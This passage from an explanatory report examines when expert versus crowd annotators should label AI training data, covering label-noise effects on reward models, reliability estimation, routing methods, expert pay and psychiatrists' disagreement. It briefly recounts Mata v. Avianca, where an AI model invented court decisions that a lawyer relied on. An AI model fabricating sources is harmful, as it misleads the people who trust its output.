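However, the two groups answered different questions. The physicians rated accuracy and harm, while the lay participants rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they were. All three models' answers may simply have been easy to understand. To show that the physicians' training made the difference, the researchers would have needed to ask both groups about accuracy. The lay group was also small and young, with an average age of about 25.

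### Preferring AI advice to a lawyer's

Schneiders and colleagues used their 18 pairs of legal answers to test whether people would rather act on the lawyers' advice or GPT-4o's. In the first experiment, 100 people in the UK each read nine answers by lawyers and nine by GPT-4o, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each. The researchers told half of them who had written each answer. Those who weren't told gave GPT-4o's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. When the researchers repeated this with 78 new people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Among people who knew the source, the ratings did not differ significantly.

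Another 110 people tried to identify which answers came from lawyers. They did a little better than chance, about equivalent to picking the lawyer's answer 59% of the time when shown one of each kind.

Nobody in this project checked which legal advice was better, so the results don't show that people prefer worse advice. Only three lawyers took part, one of them an author of the paper, and they wrote one-paragraph answers, which lawyers rarely do for clients. Schneiders and colleagues point out that lawyers hedge because they can lose their license or face a negligence claim over bad advice, while language models' answers often sound confident. GPT-4o's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, but scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula. The researchers suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. This is a guess, but if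 it is right, it is a reason to distrust lay ratings of legal advice.

To show that lay people prefer worse answers, researchers would have to establish which answer in a pair is worse and then let people choose between them. None of these three projects did both. Shekar and colleagues come closest, but in their study the low-accuracy AI answers did not score significantly higher than the doctors' answers, and six physicians who didn't know the source had found the AI's answers about as accurate as the doctors'. The invented methotrexate example shows how such a preference could arise, but how often it does in real labeling is an open question.

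### What lay readers notice that professionals neglect

There is better evidence that lay readers respond to real differences between answers. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients treated for obesity rated answers by physicians and by a language model. They scored the model higher for completeness (4.5 against 3.4 out of 5) and empathy (4.1 against 3.2), with a small difference in clarity (4.8 against 4.6). They also rated length on a scale where 3 was ideal and lower scores meant too short. The physicians' answers got 2.4 and the model's got 3.4. Patients can report that an answer was too short to be useful, which the physician who wrote it may not have noticed.

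Clarity also matters in itself, because patients have to follow the advice. *For the record* cites research in which AI-written plain-language summaries improved eye patients' understanding. But Afolabi and colleagues found that the more accurate and complete physicians judged ChatGPT's answers to be, the harder lay participants found them to understand. Training on only physicians' labels of those answers would tend to favor ones that patients find hard to follow, while using only lay people's labels would tend to favor ones that leave things out.

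Doctors' judgments of empathy also don't reliably match those of patients. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of research on empathy, includes an experiment in which lupus patients and rheumatologists rated the same answers, some by ChatGPT and some by doctors. In English, only the patients found ChatGPT significantly more empathetic, while in Chinese only the rheumatologists did.

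Answers that lay readers approve of can also be medically sound. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, AI answers to patients' common questions came across as empathetic and trustworthy, and rheumatologists rated them medically correct without knowing their source.

### When experts read their knowledge into a text

Expertise can also cause errors. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, gave crowdworkers and medical experts sentences with two highlighted medical terms and asked which relation each sentence expressed, such as "treats" or "causes". One sentence said that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. Experts marked this as "causes". Hemophilia does cause the joint disease, but the sentence says only that the two are related. Crowdworkers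 tended to read more literally and did not mark a relation.

Aroyo and Welty list "Experts are better" among seven myths about annotation. Across 12 relations, the crowd averaged 81% accuracy and the experts 79%. But the experts trailed only because of "associated with", the vaguest of the 12, on which they scored 31% and the crowd 87%. Without it, the experts would lead 84% to 80%, and they were much better at recognizing when a sentence described a symptom (79% against 63%) or a diagnostic test (89% against 72%).

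*Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2017) followed this up by comparing crowd and expert labels on 975 sentences. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of an annotator's positive labels that were right with the share of true relations the annotator found. A perfect score is 1. For the "treats" relation, the crowd scored 0.966 and the experts 0.912. For "causes", the crowd scored 0.907 and the experts 0.844, but that difference was not statistically significant.

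The test favored the crowd. Fifteen crowdworkers labeled each sentence, but only one expert did, and the experts were third-year medical students. The researchers reported the crowd's score at the best cutoff for turning 15 votes into a yes or no, but they couldn't adjust a single expert's answer this way. They also settled the disputed cases themselves. Dumitrache and colleagues attribute the crowd's higher quality to its size, since 15 people are unlikely to make the same mistake. That holds when people's mistakes are mostly independent, unlike in the methotrexate example.

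Some crowdworkers made a different kind of error. Given a sentence about "influenza treatments such as antivirals and antibiotics", they marked a "treats" relation between antivirals and antibiotics because the sentence was about treatment.

The experts made this mistake because they reported what is true in medicine, when the task was to report what the sentence states. *CrowdWorkSheets*, a guide to documenting annotation (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), gives this as a reason to consider annotators' backgrounds even when a task looks objective.

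The same thing could happen with the hospital summary. Doctors routinely prescribe folic acid alongside methotrexate to reduce its side effects. If the summary told the patient to take folic acid and the letter never mentioned it, a rheumatologist might miss the invention because any rheumatologist would expect to see that advice. A crowdworker comparing the texts line by line would be more likely to catch it. Developers can reduce this risk by asking annotators separately whether the letter says what the summary claims and whether following the summary could hurt the patient. Crowdworkers can answer the first question about as well as doctors, and perhaps better.

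### What a credential guarantees

A medical degree or a license to practice law shows that someone once passed demanding exams in a particular field and place, but not that they will spot an error in a text that reads well. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use AI documentation, observes that published evidence doesn't measure whether clinicians catch mistakes in AI-drafted notes. At Davis, the average share of words a physician changed in their drafts ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 143 of the 960 notes with detailed editing data unchanged. Many of those drafts may have needed no changes, but the range suggests that some physicians read much more closely than others, or care more about style.

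Lawyers can be just as careless. Schneiders and colleagues recount *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case in which a lawyer suing an airline relied on court decisions that an AI model had made up, even though the lawyer was capable of checking whether they existed.

Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. The cardiologists who found "continue chemotherapy" in a draft could see that the advice was outside their field, but a cancer specialist would have to decide whether the patient should continue. Even the acceptable dose of a drug can depend on the specialty. Taking 15 mg of methotrexate daily is dangerous for someone with arthritis, yet cancer doctors have prescribed that dose in five-day courses for rare placental tumors. The five physicians who rated forum answers for Afolabi and colleagues worked in fields including general practice, dermatology, radiology and anesthetics. All of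 them were trained to recognize a dangerous answer about chest pain, but a general practitioner decides far more often than a radiologist whether a patient can safely wait until Monday.

People in different professions also want different things from a text. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a small project, psychologists rated AI-written notes lower for succinctness than physicians did, possibly because short notes lose details of a patient's life that psychologists use. Doctors also often disagree with each other, even when they apply the same criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports disagreement in 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, a large set of graded AI answers to health questions.

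Legal knowledge depends more on place than medical knowledge does. Methotrexate works the same way in Glasgow as in London, but planning law differs because Scotland has its own legal system. A London lawyer could confidently approve advice that is wrong for a Scottish homeowner. Item B requires separating a dissent from a ruling, and that skill also depends on where a lawyer trained. French courts publish no dissents, so someone who has practiced only in France has had little need for it. Asking for "a lawyer" is therefore too vague for item B. The annotator should be qualified where the court sits, preferably with experience of housing cases, and should have the whole judgment to read.

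## Deciding which items go to an expert

A pharmacist would catch the daily methotrexate dose that most crowdworkers miss. But a pharmacist's time costs many times as much as a crowdworker's, and most chatbot requests have nothing to do with drugs. Developers need a way to decide which items justify the expense.

### The cost rule

Suppose a developer can buy a label either from a group of crowdworkers or from one expert. The full cost of each option is the price of the label plus the expected damage from mistakes, which is the error rate times the cost of a wrong label. The expert is the better buy when

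(crowd error rate − expert error rate) × cost of a wrong label > expert price − crowd price

In a hypothetical case, five crowdworkers charge 50 cents each, or $2.50 in all, and an expert who is right 90% of the time charges $30. If each crowdworker is right 70% of the time and they judge independently, their majority is right 84% of the time (a 31% chance that exactly three are right, 36% that four are, and 17% that all five are). Switching to the expert lowers the error rate from 16.3% to 10%, a gain of 6.3 percentage points for an extra $27.50. The expert is therefore worth hiring only if a wrong label costs more than about $436, which is the extra price divided by the gain.

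If the item misleads people, so that each crowdworker is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time. The expert lowers the error rate by 58 points and is worth hiring once a wrong label costs about $47.

A developer often can't tell whether an item is the misleading kind, but a rough probability is enough to decide. If a wrong label costs $200, the expert is worth the money on any item with at least a 14% chance of being that kind. If a wrong label costs $100, the chance has to be at least 41%.

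### Independent mistakes and shared ones

The 84% figure assumes that the crowdworkers' mistakes are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem makes the same assumption. If it holds, the expert in this example isn't worth paying for, however much a mistake would cost. Nine crowdworkers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 90.1% of the time, slightly more often than the expert is right, and cost $4.50 in total.

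But suppose that all the crowdworkers lack the same piece of knowledge, so they all label the same 70% of items correctly and get the same 30% wrong. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote is also only 70% accurate, no matter how many of them vote. The expert then prevents 20 errors per hundred items instead of six.

| Five crowdworkers | Majority is right | Errors an expert prevents per 100 items | Expert pays once a wrong label costs |
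|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independently | 84% | 6 | $436 |
| Each right 70% of the time, all wrong on the same items | 70% | 20 | $138 |
| Each right 40% of the time, independently | 32% | 58 | $47 |

Real crowds fall between the first two rows. Voting removes errors from fatigue and misclicks because they are mostly independent, but it doesn't remove mistakes about methotrexate, which have a common cause.

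### What random and systematic errors do to a reward model

The harm from a wrong label is the hardest quantity to estimate, and for training data it depends heavily on whether the errors are random.

Suppose careful annotators would choose the better of two answers 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that best fits these choices is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If random slips then reverse a quarter of the labels, the better answer wins 70% of the time and the best-fitting gap shrinks to 0.85. The reward model predicts a weaker preference but still ranks the answers correctly. As long as slips reverse fewer than half the labels, the ranking stays correct and more data will make up for the noise.

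Systematic errors can reverse the ranking. In the methotrexate example, the gap is also 0.85, but it favors the summary with the dangerous dose. More labels from the same annotators will only make the reward model's estimate of that wrong gap more precise.

Experiments suggest that reward models can tolerate some random labeling errors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed labels at random and found that reward models performed about as well as before at lower error rates, although their confidence fell. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomly corrupted scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing scores about 0.5. This was competitive with training on clean labels, though scores fell more on hard chat and reasoning questions than on safety questions.

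*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label errors with errors that depend on the length of the answers. The language model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses comparisons without a separate reward model. With clean labels, the trained model picked the preferred answer 63.3% of the time. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered this to 62.3%, and reversing 40% lowered it to 57.0%. When the reversals depended on answer length, reversing just 10% lowered it to 51.7%, barely better than chance. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the results are somewhat erratic. For example, accuracy was higher, at 54.3%, when 20% of the labels were reversed based on length. But two methods designed to withstand bad labels showed the same pattern. With 40% of labels reversed, one scored 58.8% under random reversals and 44.9% under length-dependent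 ones, while the other scored 59.8% and 52.0%.

Systematic errors are harmful when they track some feature of the answers, because the model can learn that feature. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also shifted all the ratings in the same direction, and performance hardly changed, presumably because a uniform shift rarely changes which answer wins.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the labels in a dataset of conversations, either on the pairs with the largest score gaps or on those with the smallest. Errors on the close pairs nearly destroyed the training signal, while errors on the clear ones left it largely intact. Unfortunately, people probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that error rates in public preference datasets range from slight to nearly 50%, and notes that complex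 or ambiguous prompts attract the most disagreement.

Developers may not notice the damage from wrong labels. In Wu's tests, randomly reversing 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two reward models by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu then used reward models trained on corrupted labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random when scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores the corrupted model gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

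Under the cost rule, then, one random mistake among thousands of training labels does very little harm. A mistake that most of the crowd would repeat on every similar item does much more, so an expert's label is worth the most on those items. Wrong labels matter more in a test set, because each one causes an answer to be scored incorrectly.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The rule also needs error rates, which are hard to measure because developers rarely have correct answers to check their annotators against. Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating error rates without correct answers in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene's original problem was to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers.

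It may seem impossible to grade annotators without knowing any answers, but their agreement with each other carries a lot of information. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of yes-or-no items, Ana and Chloe on 58%, and Ben and Chloe on 56%. If Ana is right with probability a and Ben with probability b, and their mistakes are independent, then

2 × (their agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

The left side is 0.48 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Chloe, and 0.12 for Ben and Chloe. Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so Ana is right 90% of the time. By the same steps, Ben is right 80% of the time and Chloe 60%.

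With many annotators who each label only some of the items, the usual procedure alternates between two estimates, as *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes:

1. Take the majority label for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake.
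3. Work out each item's most probable label again, giving more weight to annotators who make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

In the simplest version, each annotator has a single probability p of being right and gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 at 90% and 0.41 at 60%, so it takes six annotators at 60%, all giving the same opposing answer, to outweigh one at 90%.

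The full version gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table showing the probability that they choose each label given each true answer. This is useful when an annotator makes some kinds of mistakes more often than others. A cautious pharmacist might never pass a dangerous dose but flag one safe dose in five. The table needs two numbers per annotator with two labels but 20 with five labels, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full version often overfits small datasets.

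*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two assumptions behind the method: annotators make their errors independently, and each behaves the same way throughout. The method also requires the assumption that annotators are mostly better than chance, because the agreement figures for Ana, Ben and Chloe would be exactly the same if they were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Shared misunderstandings violate the independence assumption. In the methotrexate example, the method would accept the wrong dose chosen by seven annotators, lower the accuracy estimates for the three who were right, and give those three less weight on other items too. A developer can guard against this by including some items that an expert has already labeled.

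### When reliability depends on the topic

The second assumption fails whenever annotators know more about some subjects than others. Suppose a pharmacist is right on 92% of drug items and 55% of tenancy law items. If there are equal numbers of each, the pharmacist's overall reliability is 73.5%. Using that single figure gives the pharmacist's answers less than half the proper weight on drugs and about five times the proper weight on tenancy law.

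Developers can estimate an annotator's reliability separately for each topic, but each estimate then rests on fewer items. If an annotator labels 200 items and gets 80% right, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Split evenly over ten topics, that leaves 20 items each and a margin of about 18 points, which is too wide to tell a specialist from a careful reader. To reduce this problem, developers can use broader topics, or base their initial estimate on a credential and adjust it using the annotator's record.

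Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave an early statement of this difficulty for preference learning. RLHF methods treated all comparisons as if they came from one person, although people differ in expertise and each person's expertise varies by subject. The paper adds a reliability factor, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (s(X) − s(Y))))

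Here s is the true quality of each option, and β depends on both the annotator and the pair. With a quality gap of 1, an annotator with a β of 3 picks the better option 95% of the time, while one with a β of 0.1 picks it 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. The developer doesn't know anyone's β and has to learn which annotators to trust on which pairs.

An experiment tested the effect of choosing annotators by reliability on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a jointed figure walk. Four simulated annotators, each reliable in a different range of situations, compared short clips of behavior. The walking figure's average final score was 259 when the training algorithm picked annotators at random and 890 when it always asked the annotator with the highest β, the measure of reliability. Pole balancing improved from 396 to 756, but there were only five runs per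 method and the results varied widely.

Some pairs fell outside every annotator's expertise because they compared situations from different ranges. Choosing pairs of similar situations avoided this and raised the walking score to 950, but it lowered the pole-balancing score to 580, possibly because similar pairs carried less information. A compromise that also favored pairs on which the reward models disagreed scored 939 on walking and 794 on pole-balancing.

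These results show how much perfect matching could help in two simple tasks. They don't show that it is achievable, because Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the algorithm each annotator's true β, which no developer has. Their β is also always positive, so a simulated annotator outside the area of expertise guesses but never tends to prefer the worse option. β would have to be negative to represent the crowdworkers who prefer the wrong methotrexate dose.

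### Choosing whom to ask

When annotators' reliabilities are unknown, each assignment is a way both to label the item and to learn about the annotator. A developer who always asks the annotator who currently seems best never finds out that someone else is better. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Crowdsourcing Settings* (2017) studies how to choose the next annotator when both the reliabilities and the answers are unknown. It points out that one earlier scheme is impractical because it requires extensive recalculation after every label.

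With specialists, price and availability also matter. In *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025) try to choose which biomedical questions to send to which experts so that a language model improves the most within a fixed budget, such as $100.

The method first estimates which experts can answer which questions. An expert can presumably answer a question that comes from a paper they wrote, but they may also be able to answer questions from other papers. For example, a cancer researcher may well be able to answer a question about sepsis that involves the same cell processes. The method therefore treats all other pairings of expert and question as unknown rather than as failures, and learns a matching score from the known ones. If several experts could take a question, the method assigns it to the one with the highest score.

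The method then selects which questions to pay experts to answer. It gives higher scores to choices that improve the model and to questions unlike those already selected, and it divides the benefit by the cost. It also lowers an expert's priority after each assignment, which spreads the workload.

Wu, Moraffah and colleagues report promising results in simulations and with five experts on a real drug development team. The simulations were somewhat artificial. Their experts were stand-ins for the 20 most-published authors, GPT-4o judged from each author's papers which questions that author could answer, and prices were based on the prestige of the journals they published in. Publication records are a reasonable guide to researchers' expertise, but a hospital pharmacist who has published nothing may be the best person to check a discharge summary.

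### Predicting which items need an expert

So far, we have assumed that the developer knows an item belongs to a specialty. In a large mixed batch, a person or an automated system first has to sort the items, which is called routing.

The simplest approach is to route items by category. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, used specialist annotators for science and mathematics (12.2% of the items), computer code (21.9%) and languages other than English (19.9%). The remaining 46.0% are general. Routing by category works well for code, which is easy to recognize, but it would work less well for a general request that depends on one technical fact.

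Another approach is to have five crowdworkers label every item and send any item that splits them three to two to the expert, whose answer is final. If the crowdworkers are independent and each right 70% of the time, 44% of items go to the expert. At the prices above, this costs an average of $15.73 per item and leaves 7.5% of labels wrong, compared with $30 and 10% when the expert labels everything. The error rate is lower because four or five independent people who agree are seldom wrong.

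It does much worse on the misleading items. When each crowdworker is right 40% of the time, at least four of the five agree on the wrong answer for 34% of items. The expert never sees those items, and the final error rate is 39%. If all the crowdworkers make the same mistake, no misleading items reach the expert.

Recent methods replace the crowd with AI models, which makes the first pass very cheap. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts by having a language model label every pair. It then trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the labeled winner than the loser. Pairs at the top are probably labeled correctly. At the very bottom, the reward model scores the labeled loser much higher, so the method reverses those labels. People label some of the doubtful pairs just above these. A new reward model is then trained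 on the corrected labels and the trusted ones, and the cycle repeats.

On two public datasets, this method matched the accuracy of full human labeling with 6–7% of the human work. But it assumes that the first model is roughly right about the easy items and that the reward model will rank its mistakes below its correct labels. If the first model consistently misses wrong doses, the reward model will learn to do the same and rank the bad labels at the top with the trusted ones. Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample from the top, less than 0.1% of the data, which would reveal a widespread problem but could easily miss a rare one.

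Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, add a guarantee on the overall error rate. Their router gives each item an uncertainty score between 0 and 1 and uses two cutoffs. Items below the first go to a cheap model, items between the two go to a slower and better one, and the rest go to a person. To set the cutoffs, the developer collects human labels for a sample, tries many pairs of cutoffs, and estimates the error rate each pair would produce, adding a margin for sampling error. If the limit is 5%, a pair that produces 30 errors in 1,000 checked items passes, because its upper estimate is about 3.9%. A pair that produces 45 errors fails, because its upper estimate is about 5.6%. The developer then uses the cheapest pair that passes.

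On a set of mathematics problems, this cut costs by 78.51% compared with having humans label everything, while keeping errors under 5%. But the guarantee covers only the average error rate, so if 3% of a batch consists of summaries with hidden drug errors, the router could get every one wrong and still meet the limit. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so if crowdworkers supply them, it will reproduce what crowdworkers believe.

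#### How often experts and crowdworkers choose differently

The best available data on which items to send to an expert come from MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each comparison. Miranda and colleagues built the dataset for *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), a project on learning which comparisons to send to people and which to AI.

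*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref to measure how much the choice of annotators changes the labels. On the 2,885 items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha considers this a minimum, since items on which both groups agree internally tend to be easier. Even if the experts were right in every such case, having them relabel all 2,885 items would correct only about nine labels in a hundred. At a price difference of $27.50 per item, that is about $299 per corrected label, most of which could be saved by a router that identified the items where the groups disagree.

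It looks hard to identify the items that should go to an expert. Crowdworkers and experts differed about equally often whether the models being compared were closely matched (48.1% of items) or far apart (51.4%). These figures cover the whole dataset, including items on which annotators within a group disagreed. Jha measured the gap between models rather than between individual answers, so comparing the answers themselves might still reveal a pattern. The experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items, which makes it harder to say which items an expert would get right.

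Jha also had three AI models judge the pairs. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The effect is small, and its cause is unknown. But if it also holds for the models that do the first pass in a router, they will tend to be confident about some of the same items that crowdworkers get wrong.

Using several models may help, because they don't all make the same mistakes. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) sends experts only the cases on which models disagree, then uses the experts' feedback to revise the models' written labeling instructions. The revised instructions worked better than a set that experts developed by hand. Reusing feedback this way changes the cost rule considerably. If a pharmacist spends $30 worth of time explaining that arthritis patients take methotrexate weekly, and that corrects the labels on 100 later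 items, the expertise costs 30 cents per item.

### What experts charge

Pay for expert annotators varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg reporting, cites offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online data work.

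Typical offers are lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job site's tally of advertised rates, lists each platform's median hourly rate as of December 4, 2026. The medians for medicine and nursing ran from $37 at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI, and those for law ran from $20 at RWS TrainAI Community to $141 at IXO. Some of the spread is probably because platforms hire in different countries and at different levels of seniority. Developers pay the platforms' fees on top of these rates.

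The cost rule uses the price per item, which depends on how long the work takes. An expert who charges $180 an hour can check the dose in a short summary in ten minutes, for $30. A lawyer who needs an hour to read the judgment behind item B would cost $141 at IXO's median rate. If a crowd's majority would be right only 32% of the time, hiring the lawyer is worthwhile once a wrong label costs about $238, compared with $47 for a $30 check.

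Crowd labels can also cost more than they seem to. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers hired 41 crowdworkers who described themselves as English-language experts to judge whether "they" in a text meant one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23, which raised the price from $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples and were right 80.8% of the time, or about $85 per 100 correct labels. Even if every usable crowd label had been correct, the students would have been cheaper per correct label.

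### Checking credentials and finding specialists

Those 41 crowdworkers also show how unreliable self-descriptions are. A developer can check a doctor's or lawyer's license against a public register, but most fields have no such register. Mercor screens its contractors with AI-run video interviews, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). An interview can test whether candidates talk knowledgeably about their field, but those who do may still miss a wrong number in a fluent summary.

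A test on sample items comes closer to the real task, provided that people who know the subject wrote the answers. Short tests are unreliable, though. Suppose candidates must label at least 18 of 20 items correctly. Someone who is right 70% of the time will pass only about 4% of the time, but someone who is right 90% of the time will fail about a third of the time, which is wasteful when few people are qualified. With a longer test, fewer candidates are misclassified, but it takes more of the specialists' paid time. The test also has to match the specialty.

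A shortage of experts limits how much they can label, whatever the budget. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a project on opinions in text in which crowdworkers finished each round within two days, at about 41 pence per example for three labels. Experts spent several hours refining existing labels, and the researchers judged that having experts label everything from scratch would be costly and hard to scale because so few were available. Experts can cover more items by correcting a draft, but seeing the draft can also make them more likely to accept its mistakes.

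### Items that do not look specialized

These methods all work best when an item shows some sign of difficulty. A discharge summary is obviously medical, and a filter could catch the word "methotrexate". A recipe that says to keep peeled garlic in olive oil on the counter looks like ordinary cooking advice, but a food safety specialist would know that botulism bacteria can grow in the jar. Crowdworkers would probably approve the recipe without hesitation, and a language model that missed the danger would be just as confident. The same problem arises with words that only members of a community recognize as insulting.

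One partial remedy is to have experts sort items rather than label them. A pharmacist can glance at an item and decide whether it needs a closer look in ten seconds, which at $180 an hour costs 50 cents, the same as one crowd label in the example above.

Another option is to send experts a random sample that includes items the router classifies as easy. If 1% of those easy items contain a hidden specialist error, a sample of 300 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one. At $30 per item, that costs $9,000. This works only if each item reaches the right expert, and the pharmacist may know no more than anyone else about the garlic. Several specialists would therefore have to review each item, which raises the cost. That may still be cheap for a model that gives advice to millions of people.

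## When experts disagree with each other

In MultiPref, the two experts disagreed on half of the items. The cost rule doesn't account for such disagreement, because it assumes that an expert is usually right and that their answer settles the matter. When two qualified people give different labels, a developer needs to know why before deciding whether to hire a third, look for a better specialist or keep both labels.

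If two diabetes specialists judge item C, the advice on fasting with type 1 diabetes, and only one approves it, one of them may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a wrong insulin dose. Better matching prevents mistakes that come from not knowing the subject, but specialists also contradict themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites research in which pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

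The specialists may instead disagree because they lack information. If the question leaves out whether the person has recently had dangerously low blood sugar, one specialist may picture a stable patient and the other a fragile one, and a better-matched specialist would also have to guess.

The medical evidence may also be uncertain. If the trials on adjusting insulin during Ramadan conflict, two specialists who know them well can weigh them differently. Matching keeps out people who don't know the trials, but specialists can still disagree about a question that nobody has settled.

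Finally, the two may agree on the facts but have different professional values. One thinks a doctor should advise against a risky fast, while the other expects the person to fast anyway and wants to make it safer. If a developer hired only specialists who share one of these outlooks, the labels would be more consistent, but only because the other view was missing.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

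Mental health advice is a hard test of expert agreement because no laboratory result shows whether a reply was good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each generated 90 of the responses.

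The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric, practicing on other examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated every response on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it. The table shows their average ratings and the single-rater reliability, which is the intraclass correlation for one psychiatrist's ratings.

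| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Single-rater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
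| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Reliability below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor, and every factor fell below that. Across all factors, reliability was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.525. If other psychiatrists disagree to the same degree, nine would be needed for their average rating to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability. The boundaries factor would need 32.

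Disagreement was greatest on high-risk topics. On responses about hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' average by about 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant but only about 0.14 points.

These reliability figures can make the psychiatrists seem further apart than they were, because most of the responses were fairly good and the intraclass correlation tends to be low when items differ little. Raters A and C gave identical ratings a third of the time. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gives an extreme example. Four raters judged how far various models recognized a user's growing delusions. For four models that stayed at the lowest stage throughout, chance-corrected agreement was slightly negative, although the raters agreed more about these models than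 about any others.

### Three outlooks

After the ratings, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first checked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed responses that avoided harm even if they did little else. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and said that a safe but cold reply could make someone close the chat and not try again. Rater C stressed cultural context, because a response that suits one community may be wrong for another.

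The boundaries factor shows most clearly how such outlooks affect ratings. It covers whether a response makes clear what an AI can and can't do and advises professional help when needed. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In the interview, Rater C explained that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

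This is good evidence that the psychiatrists had different standards, since carelessness wouldn't produce such a regular pattern. But the rubric also contributed to the disagreement. Level 2 combined two faults, having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, while level 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role. A response that had no disclaimer but sensibly recommended a therapist fit neither level. If the researchers had asked separately whether the response said it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional help, the psychiatrists might have agreed on both answers, though they would still have disagreed about whether the disclaimer was necessary.

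Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which means the raters agreed less than they would by chance. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one rater scored a response high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when raters use different parts of the scale. If A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, they would differ by two points every time. Two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would differ less on average, because both would often come from the same person. The single-rater reliability of 0.087, which is low but positive, suggests that this second explanation is closer to what happened.

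Rater C's consistent ratings of 2 barely change how the responses rank, so a reward model trained on those rankings would learn almost nothing about Rater C's objection. But if a developer uses the average ratings to decide whether a model is safe to release, Rater C's ratings could determine the result.

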